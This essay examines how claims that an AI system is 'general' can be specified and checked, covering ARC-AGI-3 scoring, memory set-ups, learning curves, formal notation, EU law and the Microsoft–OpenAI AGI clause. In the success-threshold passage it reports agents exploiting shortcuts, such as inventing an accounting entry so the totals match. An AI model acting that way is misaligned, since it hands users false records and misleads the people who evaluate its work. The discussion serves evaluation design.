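The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, its score for completing that level is

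*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%, though the testers stop a system at five times the human count. Later levels count for more. With five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Two systems can get similar scores even if only one of them finishes every level. A system that matches people on the first four levels and fails the fifth gets 10/15, or 67%, while one that finishes all five but takes 26% more actions than the baseline gets 63%.

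Only moves in the game count as actions, so the score measures how much experience a system needs with a game but not how much computation it uses.

The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions, counting only the people who completed that level. The players were 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they were given. The foundation originally used the second-best player's result, but found that one lucky early choice could set the baseline. It kept a game only if at least two people finished it, which is the basis for its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games.

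momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a method that would produce the result they wanted. The figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* partly support the complaint. On the public games, which are the easier ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Every game is solvable by *somebody*, but a typical person fails more often than not. A system that matches the baseline on every level does much better than the average tester, whose score on the public games OpenAI estimates at 48%.

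### Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Later that spring GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. OpenAI wrote on its launch page that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true of the 99.9% score.

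With the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model thinks, so it is fairer to compare them at the same setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these figures among others:

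| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model is the same in both columns, so the gap shows how much its score depends on what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the problem in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI and the adapter both combine the two changes, so neither comparison shows how much each change contributed.

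The adapter contains no strategies for the games, only ways of managing memory that OpenAI already used in its products, so Astra's gain didn't come from hints about the games. Software that people build for this test can raise scores through such hints, and then some of the skill belongs to the programmers. One such program, the Duke harness, raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

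The 62.7% score is useful for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same interface. The higher scores are a better guide to how well Astra learns such games in ordinary use. The set-up that produced them is also closer to the human test in one respect, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize nevertheless expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard set-up, and now reports both scores.

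Neither score shows how much relevant practice Astra had in training, which matters on Chollet's definition. A developer could train a model on many artificial games in the same style. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours although the prompt didn't mention it. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such training harder. But ARC Prize's report on Astra has no estimate of the model's past experience, so the scores measure efficiency within a game and not over the model's whole history.

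Even within a game, whether Astra is more efficient than people depends on whether efficiency is measured in actions or money. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. But the run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people have to learn.

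### Astra on other tests

The AGI Society compared Astra against many proposed tests of general intelligence, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It concluded that there is no generally accepted test and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. For the imitation game, it cited evidence from earlier GPT models.

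Many of the proposals test performance. In the Coffee Test, for example, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Others test learning, including ARC-AGI and an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which measures how well an agent adapts to automatically generated environments.

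OpenAI's own results for Astra, which the society lists, are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores are not percentiles, so to place Astra among the levels of Morris and colleagues, we would need to know how skilled adults do on the same tasks. A score of 41.4% might be poor, or it might be better than most of those adults could manage.

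There are fewer tests of learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework, lists learning as one of ten faculties to test and says that existing benchmarks have large gaps in covering it.

The AGI Society also points out that an ability several systems show together isn't necessarily one that Astra has. Within days of the launch, for example, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it.

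### Can a model learn if its weights are fixed?

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it. Playing a game therefore doesn't change them, which might suggest that Astra learned nothing.

But Astra worked out what the controls did, wrote down the rules in a shorthand it had invented, and used them to plan. One of its notes read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which recorded the turn, the player's position, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. This is *learning in context*, in which the text in a model's input changes what the model does next. *Learning in weights* changes the numbers stored in the model. Whether Astra learns depends on which parts we count as the system.

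| What counts as the system | Can it learn a new game? | How long the learning lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | No | – |
| The weights and the current conversation | Yes | Until the conversation ends |
| The weights and a store of notes | Yes | As long as it keeps and consults the notes |
| The model and the company that retrains it | Yes | Into later versions |

Counting only the weights as the system is hard to justify. A file of weights on a disk can't play a game or translate a letter, so by that standard Astra couldn't learn, but it couldn't *do* anything either.

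*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use and companies often don't disclose the separate parts. It acknowledges the drawback that a model's intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. ARC Prize met this problem when it tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a set-up that let the model run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize credits the results to the model and its tools together, since its human testers had no such help.

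Hendrycks and colleagues object to using a long context in place of long-term memory, which they call a "capability contortion". They argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest instead a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

Learning from notes and learning by changing a model's weights have different limits. Suppose a firm teaches an assistant a procedure by giving it 5,000 words of notes. The assistant has to reread them whenever it needs the procedure, and a hundred such procedures would take half a million words. It could search for the relevant notes, but then it might miss a connection between two procedures that it never reads together. Changing the weights could avoid the rereading, but the new training might damage an older skill.

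Learning in context may still be learning despite these differences in cost, duration and capacity, but they limit what we can infer from ARC-AGI-3. Its designers intended people to be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes, and the test doesn't require a player to remember the game a month later. A system could score 99.9% on it and still score zero for long-term memory storage. In April, Todd listed learning from experience beyond about a week's worth of context among the things AI did worse than almost all humans.

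### Speed of learning also depends on the tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues say that definitions based on learning come with a clear metric, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, while definitions based on performance need an ever-expanding set of benchmarks.

We can't measure the speed of learning without choosing what to learn. Suppose Alice and Beth move to another town, where Alice memorises each route in ten minutes and Beth learns the map in two hours. Alice is the faster learner if they have to reach five places, because she is ready after 50 minutes, but Beth is faster if they have to reach thirty, which takes Alice five hours.

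The mix of tasks matters as much as the number. One learner might take 2 hours to pick up a new card game and 40 hours to master new accounting software, while another takes 6 hours and 20 hours. Which one learns faster overall depends on how many tasks of each kind there are.

| Share of card games among the tasks | First learner's average | Second learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 hours | 13 hours |
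| 90% | 5.8 hours | 7.4 hours |

The second learner is faster on average if the two kinds of task are equally common, and the first is faster if nine tasks in ten are card games. Weights can reverse the results of tests of breadth in the same way. A system that never learns a task has no learning time to average, so someone has to decide how much a failure counts.

ARC-AGI-3 can produce a single number because its designers chose what to test and how to score it. Every game has equal weight, later levels count for more than earlier ones, and a failed level scores zero. All the games are turn-based and take place on a grid. The score tells us about learning games like these, but we can't infer from it how fast Astra would learn a firm's bookkeeping or how to calm an angry customer.

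Learning tests, unlike performance tests, also require testers to know something about what the system has already encountered, because a task is new only relative to that experience. As systems become broader, fewer ordinary tasks are new to them, so learning becomes harder to test. This is one reason to invent strange games.

### When the verdicts are opposite

Let *p*(*t*) be the share of tasks in some domain that a system can do to the required standard after *t* hours of practice on each. Definitions based on performance are mainly about *p*(0), the share it can do without practice, while definitions based on learning are about how steeply *p* rises with practice.

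Suppose a collection of fixed programs can do 60% of the tasks and never improves, while a novice can do 5% at first and 80% after 100 hours of practice on each. If "general" means being able to do at least half the tasks without practice, the programs are general and the novice is not. If it means being able to learn at least half within 100 hours each, only the novice is general, because the programs learn nothing. The two definitions agree about a system that can already do most of the tasks and learns quickly, and about one that can do few and learns slowly.

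Real systems have come close to producing both kinds of disagreement. In the spring of 2026, the leading models could do coding tasks that take people several hours, yet scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Their users had good reason to call them broad, while ARC Prize concluded that they were far from learning as people do. That conclusion may have been partly wrong, since Sol's later results suggest that the standard set-up hid some of the models' ability to learn. Astra, by contrast, learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people who succeed at them, but completes fewer than half the tasks on AutomationBench.

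Morris and colleagues overlook this kind of disagreement when they suggest that their "Competent AGI" level is probably the best match for several earlier definitions, including Murray Shanahan's. Shanahan's definition is about learning, so the novice could meet it long before matching the median skilled adult on most tasks.

Someone who needs the accounts done by Friday should care about *p*(0), but an employer choosing a trainee, or a regulator trying to predict what a model will be able to do next year, has more reason to care about the slope. Morris and colleagues expect that a system that gains the ability to learn new skills may move up their levels faster. A safety test that measures only what a model can do today could therefore miss a dangerous skill that it could learn from a few pages of notes, without any change to its weights.

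## What must be stated before a claim of generality can be checked?

Anyone who claims that a system is general must state eight things before others can check the claim: which tasks it covers, how much weight each task gets, what counts as success, what share of the tasks the system must succeed at, how consistently it must succeed on repeated tries, what resources it may use, how much it may learn first, and who or what it is being compared with. If any of these is missing, two testers can examine the same system, make no mistakes, and reach opposite conclusions.

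Imagine that a software company advertises an assistant that can do "general office work", and that several customers test it.

### How each omission leaves the verdict open

Suppose a company claims that its AI assistant is general. One customer tries it on documents, spreadsheets and email, and it does well. Another also asks it to phone suppliers about late deliveries, which it can't do. The company can't say that either customer ran the wrong test, because it never said whether the claim's *task domain*, the set of tasks it covers, included phone calls.

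A third customer's staff answer 90 emails a day, at three minutes each, and 10 payroll queries, at 45 minutes each. The assistant handles every email and none of the payroll queries, so it succeeds at 90% of the tasks, but those tasks take up only 270 of the 720 minutes, or 37.5% of the working time. Both figures are correct, so anyone specifying the *task distribution* has to state whether a task counts by how often it comes up, how long it takes or how serious a mistake would be.

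The *success threshold* matters just as much. A manager willing to spend ten minutes tidying up a report might accept 85% of the assistant's reports, while one who wants to send them out unread might accept 40%. The threshold may also need to cover how the system got its result. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to test AI agents, reports that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores and that evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. For example, an assistant told to make two sets of accounts agree could invent an entry, and a test that only compares the totals would count this as a success.

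A claim of generality must state what *share of tasks* the system must do, as well as a threshold for each task. Morris and colleagues use "most" cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's charter uses "most economically valuable work". An assistant that succeeds at 60% of office tasks can do "most" of them if the word means more than half, but falls far short if it means nearly all.

A score from single tries can hide differences in *reliability*. Suppose two assistants each succeed on 97% of single tries. The first has a 3% chance of failing on each try, whatever the task. The second always fails at the same 3% of tasks and never at the others. If a firm runs each task ten times, the first assistant has only a 74% chance of getting all ten runs of a task right, while the second gets all ten right on 97% of the tasks. The firm can also learn which tasks not to give the second assistant, but it can't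 predict when the first will fail.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and they passed every family when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The best models could do these tasks, but not reliably. For one of the 18 models, the gap between the lenient and the strict score was 80 percentage points.

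The 86% comes from an exam that concentrates on known weak spots, so it does not estimate reliability in everyday use. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a customer whose work is all text might see fewer failures. Which score matters depends on the job. Someone who asks for four slogans and picks the best needs one success in four, but a payroll department needs the right answer every month.

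Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed why the *resource budget* matters, and it also matters when comparing companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads one widely used index of model ability at its highest thinking setting. At the next setting down, it ties with its rivals at 62 points. In most of the charts OpenAI published for its GPT-6.2 models, the two companies' best scores are similar, but OpenAI's models reach any given score much more cheaply. So which model is best can depend on how much a customer is willing to spend. An agent's cost also varies with the software around it and the amount of text it processes, which Lassiter and Bent say existing evaluations don't account for.

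Some tests build the budget into the score, which can create a new ambiguity. In a common navigation test, an agent that reaches its goal scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took, and one that fails scores zero. An agent that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary averages 0.5. So does an agent that takes the shortest route to half of its goals and never reaches the rest. If the claim states the success rate and the limit on distance separately, readers can tell these two agents apart.

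Every firm has its own expense codes, and the assistant gets them right only after 20 corrected examples, so it passes only if the test allows that many. A *learning allowance* specifies how much instruction and practice the system gets before its results count, and it should also specify whether the developer could have trained the system on the same tasks.

The last item is the *comparator*, which a claim needs only if it makes a comparison. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes what can go wrong when researchers reuse an existing human baseline. The ReliabilityBench test has results from 189 people in the United States and Britain, aged 19 to 78, on subjects such as simple arithmetic, geography and science. But the dataset contains no information about the individuals, so researchers can't use it to compare a model with, for example, graduates or people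 under 30. A company that claimed its model beat "people" on this test could mean only that mixed group.

### Writing the claim as a formula

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar turns most of these items into notation. Instead of saying that an agent *A* is an AGI, he writes

AGI(*A* | *T*, μ, Π, *B*)

which means that *A* is an AGI relative to a set of tasks *T*, a distribution μ that gives each task its weight, a score Π and a budget *B*. The budget covers computation, memory, practice, time and the use of tools. On this view "*A* is an AGI" is an unfinished sentence, like "Leeds is to the north", which is neither true nor false until someone says what it is north of.

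An agent has to meet nine requirements. The one for breadth is

P(Π(τ, *A*; *B*) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is a task drawn at random according to μ, θ is the success threshold, and δ is the share of failures allowed. If θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, the agent must score at least 0.8 on at least 95% of the tasks, by weight. The requirement for adaptivity has the same form but uses the agent's score after a learning allowance, a fixed amount of practice on each task. The other seven requirements concern benefiting from earlier tasks, combining tasks, coping with small changes to a task, pursuing broadly stated goals, using tools, judging one's own chances of success, and obeying constraints.

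The notation is more useful than the nine requirements, two of which exclude a perfect agent. Those two require an agent to score higher by a fixed margin after practising on other tasks than it would without the practice, and higher with tools than without them. An agent that gets full marks on every task without practice or tools can't improve, so it doesn't qualify.

Majumdar usually takes Π in the formula to be the expected score on a task, which is an average over repeated tries. If the threshold is 0.95, the assistant that fails unpredictably passes every task, because it scores 0.97 on each, while the assistant with fixed weaknesses fails 3% of them. If consistency matters, the score has to include it, for example by giving 1 to a task only when four tries in a row succeed.

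### How easily can a small change overturn the verdict?

Majumdar argues that generality is fragile, because an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy it. He summarises an agent's scores either by their mean or by the highest score that the agent reaches on at least a share 1 − δ of the tasks (95% of them if δ is 0.05). These two summaries respond very differently to such a change in the mix.

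Take an agent that scores 0.9 on the tasks it can do and 0 on the others.

| Share of tasks it can't do | Mean score | Score it reaches on at least 95% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.891 | 0.9 |
| 2% | 0.882 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 0.855 | 0.9 |
| 6% | 0.846 | 0 |

When the share of failed tasks rises from 5% to 6%, the mean score barely changes, but the score the agent reaches on at least 95% of tasks drops from 0.9 to 0. The agent now reaches 0.9 on only 94% of tasks and scores 0 on the rest. An equally large rise in failures, from 1% to 2%, doesn't change the score reached on at least 95% of tasks.

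Majumdar's theorem doesn't establish as much as he claims in his summary. He measures a change in the mix of tasks by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest amount by which the weight of any group of tasks changes. His proof moves a weight η onto a task that the agent fails, and it assumes that η is larger than δ, the failure rate that the claim tolerates. If the claim tolerates a 5% failure rate, the proof therefore needs a change of more than five percentage points, which isn't arbitrarily small.

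Majumdar's own definitions guarantee some stability. A change of size η can add at most η to the weight of the tasks that the agent fails. If it fails a share *f* of the tasks and the claim tolerates δ, no change smaller than δ − *f* can make it break the breadth requirement. For example, an agent that fails 1% when the limit is 5% still meets the requirement after any change of less than four percentage points. Only an agent exactly at the limit is as fragile as he says. He makes a similar slip in his theorem on robustness, which treats any harm as breaking a guarantee, even though the guarantee tolerates harm to a share δ of the tasks.

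A claim should therefore state its margin as well as its verdict. Even then, a large change in the mix of tasks can make the claim false, and such changes are common. A firm that opens an office in Germany may find that half its invoices are in German. Customers also change the mix when they come to trust an assistant with easy work and start giving it harder work.

Majumdar is right that the verdict can depend on the distribution, but he again goes a little too far. For a finite list of tasks, he proves that an agent's mean score under the least favourable distribution equals its lowest score on any single task. He concludes that no claim based on a fixed mean score can hold for every distribution. But such a claim does hold for every distribution if the agent's lowest score is above the required mean. For example, a program that adds whole numbers of up to 100 digits without error is equally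 good under any weighting of the sums. The weights matter for broad systems because every one so far fails at something.

Another theorem is about practice. Suppose an agent has learned from *n* tasks drawn from μ. The expected difference between its mean score on those tasks and its mean score on the whole distribution is at most

√(2*I*/*n*)

where *I* measures how much information the agent has kept about the particular tasks it practised on. With 1,000 tasks and an *I* of 5, the practice score is within 0.1 of the true mean on average. With an *I* of 500 the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, since scores only run from 0 to 1. Majumdar infers that if *I* is small, good results in practice can't certify good results elsewhere. The formula implies the opposite, because a small *I* makes the gap small. It is an agent that has memorised a great deal about its practice tasks whose practice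 scores we can't trust, which is why a learning allowance should keep the test tasks out of training.

### What an undecidability theorem leaves to testing

Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly determine, from the description of any given agent, whether that agent is an AGI. He relies on H. G. Rice's 1953 theorem, which is roughly that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has some property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar concludes that an AI system can't certify its own generality, and that plans for self-improvement that depend on such certificates are "ill-posed".

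Even if the argument works, it rules out only a method that is never wrong about any agent. It doesn't prevent testers from being right about a particular agent, or from using a method with a small and known chance of error.

The argument may also fail for his definition, because Rice's theorem depends on some programs running for ever, whereas a time limit ends every run. A tester who could calculate the weights and the scores could, in principle, work through the most heavily weighted tasks until the remaining ones had a combined weight of only 0.1%. The tester would then know the share of failures to within 0.1 percentage points. That would settle whether an agent passes unless it is extremely close to the limit on failures, and testing more tasks would settle closer cases. Only an agent exactly at the limit might never get a verdict.

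Nobody will run that many tasks, so testers take a sample. Suppose the claim is that an assistant fails fewer than 5% of tasks. One simple test draws 59 tasks at random from the distribution and requires success at all of them. An assistant that fails 5% of tasks has just under a 5% chance of passing, but one that fails only 2% still has a 70% chance of being rejected. If the test instead uses 300 tasks and allows up to eight failures, the assistant that fails 5% has about a 3% chance of passing, and the one that fails 2% has about an 85% chance.

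These figures hold only if the sample comes from the distribution in the claim. Majumdar argues that no finite record of tests can settle the question for every possible distribution. That is correct, since we can learn little about German invoices from a sample of English ones.

An AI system could run the same kind of test on itself or its successor, with the same chance of statistical error. People would still have reason to worry about whether it ran the test honestly, but Rice's theorem is not relevant to that worry.

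### A scale in words

A full specification takes a lot of work, and some decisions need only a rough idea of how general a system is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a scale for governing AI agents, with five levels above zero.

| Level | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
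| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human cognition | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

They rate generality separately from autonomy, from an agent's power to affect its surroundings, and from the complexity of its goals. On their scales, the Waymo car is more autonomous than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but less general. OpenAI's charter combines autonomy and generality by requiring systems to be "highly autonomous" as well as better than people at most work.

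Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want the scale to help regulators decide whether rules should cover one sector or many. A specialised agent can do serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to cause trouble across the economy. People may use a general agent in ways nobody planned for. The difference between G.1 and G.3 is large enough to guide that decision, even without numbers.

The upper levels are harder to apply. Whether a current model has reached G.4 could depend on whether law counts as one domain or ten. The levels also don't specify how well an agent must perform, how often or at what cost. Both ChatGPT-3.5, which could only produce text, and Claude, which could operate a computer, are at G.3, so the scale can miss a difference that matters a great deal for office work.

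### "Significant generality" in European law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. Companies that provide such models have extra duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. But the definition doesn't include a minimum number of tasks, a way to tell two tasks apart, or a standard for competence.

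The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) use training compute and type of output as proxies for generality. As a guide, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A working paper earlier that year had set the compute threshold at 10<sup>22</sup>. In *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick compares the two documents, notes that the Commission's position changed on several points, and expects it to keep changing with the technology.

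Computation has the advantage of being "straightforward for providers to estimate", according to the guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters by its training tokens and then by six, so a model with 8 billion parameters that trains on 2.1 trillion tokens uses about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A company can calculate this before training starts, but it can't test a model's breadth until the model exists. Early warning matters most for models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, whose providers have stricter duties because of the risks these models may pose. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks if a model reaches that threshold or they expect it to.

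But the total computation is the same whether the tokens come from a whole library or from a single kind of record. The condition about output excludes some narrow models, such as those that forecast the weather, but not a speech transcription model trained with a great deal of computation, which produces text but does only one job. The two conditions can also miss systems that do many jobs, such as a small, efficiently trained model that handles many kinds of office work, or a robot controller that has learned hundreds of household jobs but produces movements instead of words.

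According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), models below the threshold may still qualify and models above it may not, depending on whether they show "significant generality", which the guidelines don't define. The substitutes therefore settle the easy cases, but in hard ones companies and regulators still have to apply the phrase that the substitutes were meant to replace.

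The law changed in July 2026, but this problem remains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. Among other things, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems and simplified paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. A company with an unusual model may now face enforcement that depends on what "significant generality" means.

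### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter was a statement of aims, but its definition of AGI later affected a commercial agreement. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence covered only pre-AGI technology. In 2023, OpenAI repeated the charter's definition in a public account of its structure and said that its nonprofit's board would decide when the company had attained AGI.

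The definition leaves nearly every item open, including whether to measure economically valuable work by hours, wages or profits, which humans the systems must outperform, and how much help a "highly autonomous" system may have. The board would have had to fill these gaps itself, and OpenAI had a financial interest in the answer.

In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", and it reflects what customers will pay for. But a narrow system that designed very successful drugs could earn that much, while a system that could do every office job might earn little if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. The word "capable"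 also makes the test a forecast, because the profits don't have to exist yet.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The verdict mattered less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. The panel reduced the conflict of interest, but the companies didn't say what test the experts would use, so two honest panels could have disagreed about the same system.

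By September 2026 the word no longer had this role. Brockman said that "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract, which meant that neither company needed a verdict on whether it had been reached. The contract's history suggests adding a ninth item to the list for claims with legal or financial consequences, which is who judges the result.

### A sample specification for office work

The company with the office assistant could replace its slogan with a claim like the one below, which is an illustration with invented figures. The claim is about breadth, so the assistant is given instructions, and how quickly it learns doesn't count.

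| Item | What the claim states |
|---|---|
| Task domain | Administration, bookkeeping, customer support and personnel work that staff in English-speaking firms do at a computer in four hours or less. Phone calls and work that requires a professional licence are excluded. |
| Task distribution | Each kind of task counts in proportion to the hours that staff at 40 named firms spent on it in the first half of 2026. |
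| Success threshold | Two experienced reviewers, who don't know who did the work, would both use it without correction. A payment to the wrong person, a leak of private data or an invented record is always a failure. |
| Share of tasks | At least 80% overall, and at least 60% of the sampled tasks in each of the four fields. |
| Reliability | A task counts as done only if the assistant succeeds at four versions of it, with different names, figures and layouts. |
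| Resource budget | For each version, twice the median worker's time, $10 of computing, ordinary office software and the web. A person may answer one question from a prepared script. |
| Learning allowance | A 30-page company handbook and three worked examples of each kind of task. The developer has not trained the assistant on the test tasks, and the assistant keeps no notes from one test task to the next. |
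| Comparator | 100 people with at least two years' experience in the field do a sample of the same tasks without AI. The testers publish each person's results next to the assistant's. |
| Judge | A testing organisation with no financial interest in the result, which draws the tasks after the company has fixed the version of the assistant. |

The judge draws 300 tasks from the distribution, and the assistant meets the overall standard if it fails no more than 48. An assistant with a true failure rate of 20% would have a little under a 5% chance of meeting the standard, while one with a rate of 12% would have about a 98% chance.

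The separate minimum for each field prevents an assistant from qualifying as general while failing an entire field. If personnel work takes up 15% of the hours, an assistant that failed all of it and nothing else would still have about a 70% chance of meeting the overall standard. The company could then sell it as a "general" office assistant even though it couldn't do personnel work.

The claim is not that the assistant is as good as an office worker, but customers can use the published human results to make that comparison for the workers they have in mind. A customer who thinks 80% is too low can apply a stricter limit to the same results, but one who wants the assistant to make phone calls will need a new test.

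## Should the word be kept, split into several terms or dropped?

People should split the word "general" into several terms when a purchase, a law or a forecast, for example, depends on whether a system counts as general. Elsewhere the word does little harm, because many useful words vary in meaning in the same ways. Most proposed replacements leave open the same choices that make "general" unclear.

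### How a useful word can vary

In the simplest form of ambiguity, a word has unrelated meanings, as when "bank" means a place that keeps money or the side of a river. When the meanings are related, as with the mouth of a person and the mouth of a river, linguists call the ambiguity *polysemy*.

Other words have one meaning that the context has to complete. At a party, "everyone is here" means everyone on the guest list, not everyone alive. "Tall" needs a standard. In an example from LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity*, a young man is tall in his gymnastics club but might not be at a trial for a professional basketball team. "Tall" is also *vague*, because even among basketball players no exact height separates tall from not tall. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and Vagueness* treats vagueness and ambiguity as different kinds of uncertainty. Specifying which "bank" is meant removes the ambiguity, but "tall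 for a basketball player" still leaves borderline cases.

A word can also leave out a detail. "Uncle" applies to both a mother's brother and a father's brother, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it unspecified rather than ambiguous.

*Ambiguity, generality, and indeterminacy* (1990) describes the test by contradiction as the best-known test for ambiguity. The test asks whether a speaker could truthfully affirm and deny the same sentence about the same thing. "That's a bank and it isn't a bank" can be true of a branch of Barclays, which isn't a riverbank, but "He's an uncle and he isn't an uncle" can't be true of anyone, whether he is a mother's brother or a father's. By this test "general" is ambiguous, because a computer with no software is general in the sense that it could run any program, but not in the sense that would require it to translate a sentence.

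"He's tall and he isn't tall" can be true if the speaker changes the standard halfway through, even though "tall" keeps the same sense. We can tell a change of standard from a change of sense by adding the missing phrase. "Tall for a gymnast" and "tall for a basketball player" are both about height. But adding "at office work" or "for a chatbot" to "general" never turns a claim about what one system can do into a claim about how scores correlate across fifty systems, so these are two separate senses.

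### Which model fits which sense

When "general" refers to breadth, it depends on a standard of comparison, as "tall" does. A gymnastics coach and a basketball coach may disagree about whether the same person is tall and both be right. Likewise, one customer may call an office assistant general while another denies it because the assistant can't phone suppliers, and both may be right. They need a list of tasks rather than a new word. Even with the list, some vagueness will remain, since nobody can say why 80% of the tasks should be enough and 79% too few.

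Universality is a property of a design and the common factor is a property of a group, so no choice of tasks or standard could make them mean the same thing. They are still related, much like the uses of "healthy" for a person, a diet that produces health and a complexion that is a sign of it. People think of universality as something a broad mind needs, and of a common factor as a sign that a population has broad minds in it. This makes "general" easier to misuse than a word like "bank", whose river and money meanings are less closely related. People move from what a design could compute to what a machine can do without noticing the change.

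"General-purpose" is another related meaning, the one in "general store", and it depends on what the owner offers.

Breadth, adaptability and evenness are harder to classify, because they might be separate meanings or parts of one overall judgment. "Healthy" expresses an overall judgment of this kind, covering the heart, the joints, freedom from disease and more. The linguist Galit Sassoon has argued that such adjectives differ in how they combine their dimensions. A person normally has to be well in every respect that matters to be healthy, but one illness is enough to make someone sick. That is why "healthy except for his knees" sounds natural and "sick except for his knees" doesn't. "General except for long-term memory" also sounds natural, which suggests that people expect a general system to be at least adequate in every respect that matters. This may be why so many people object to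 calling a chatbot general after it makes one silly mistake.

Kennedy suggests that "large", said of a city, can mean large in population or large in area, with different truth conditions for each. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply in *Multidimensional Adjectives* that a speaker can also mean a combination of the two. "General" can be used in both ways. ARC Prize defines AGI by learning alone, while Morris and colleagues judge it mostly by performance but also include learning.

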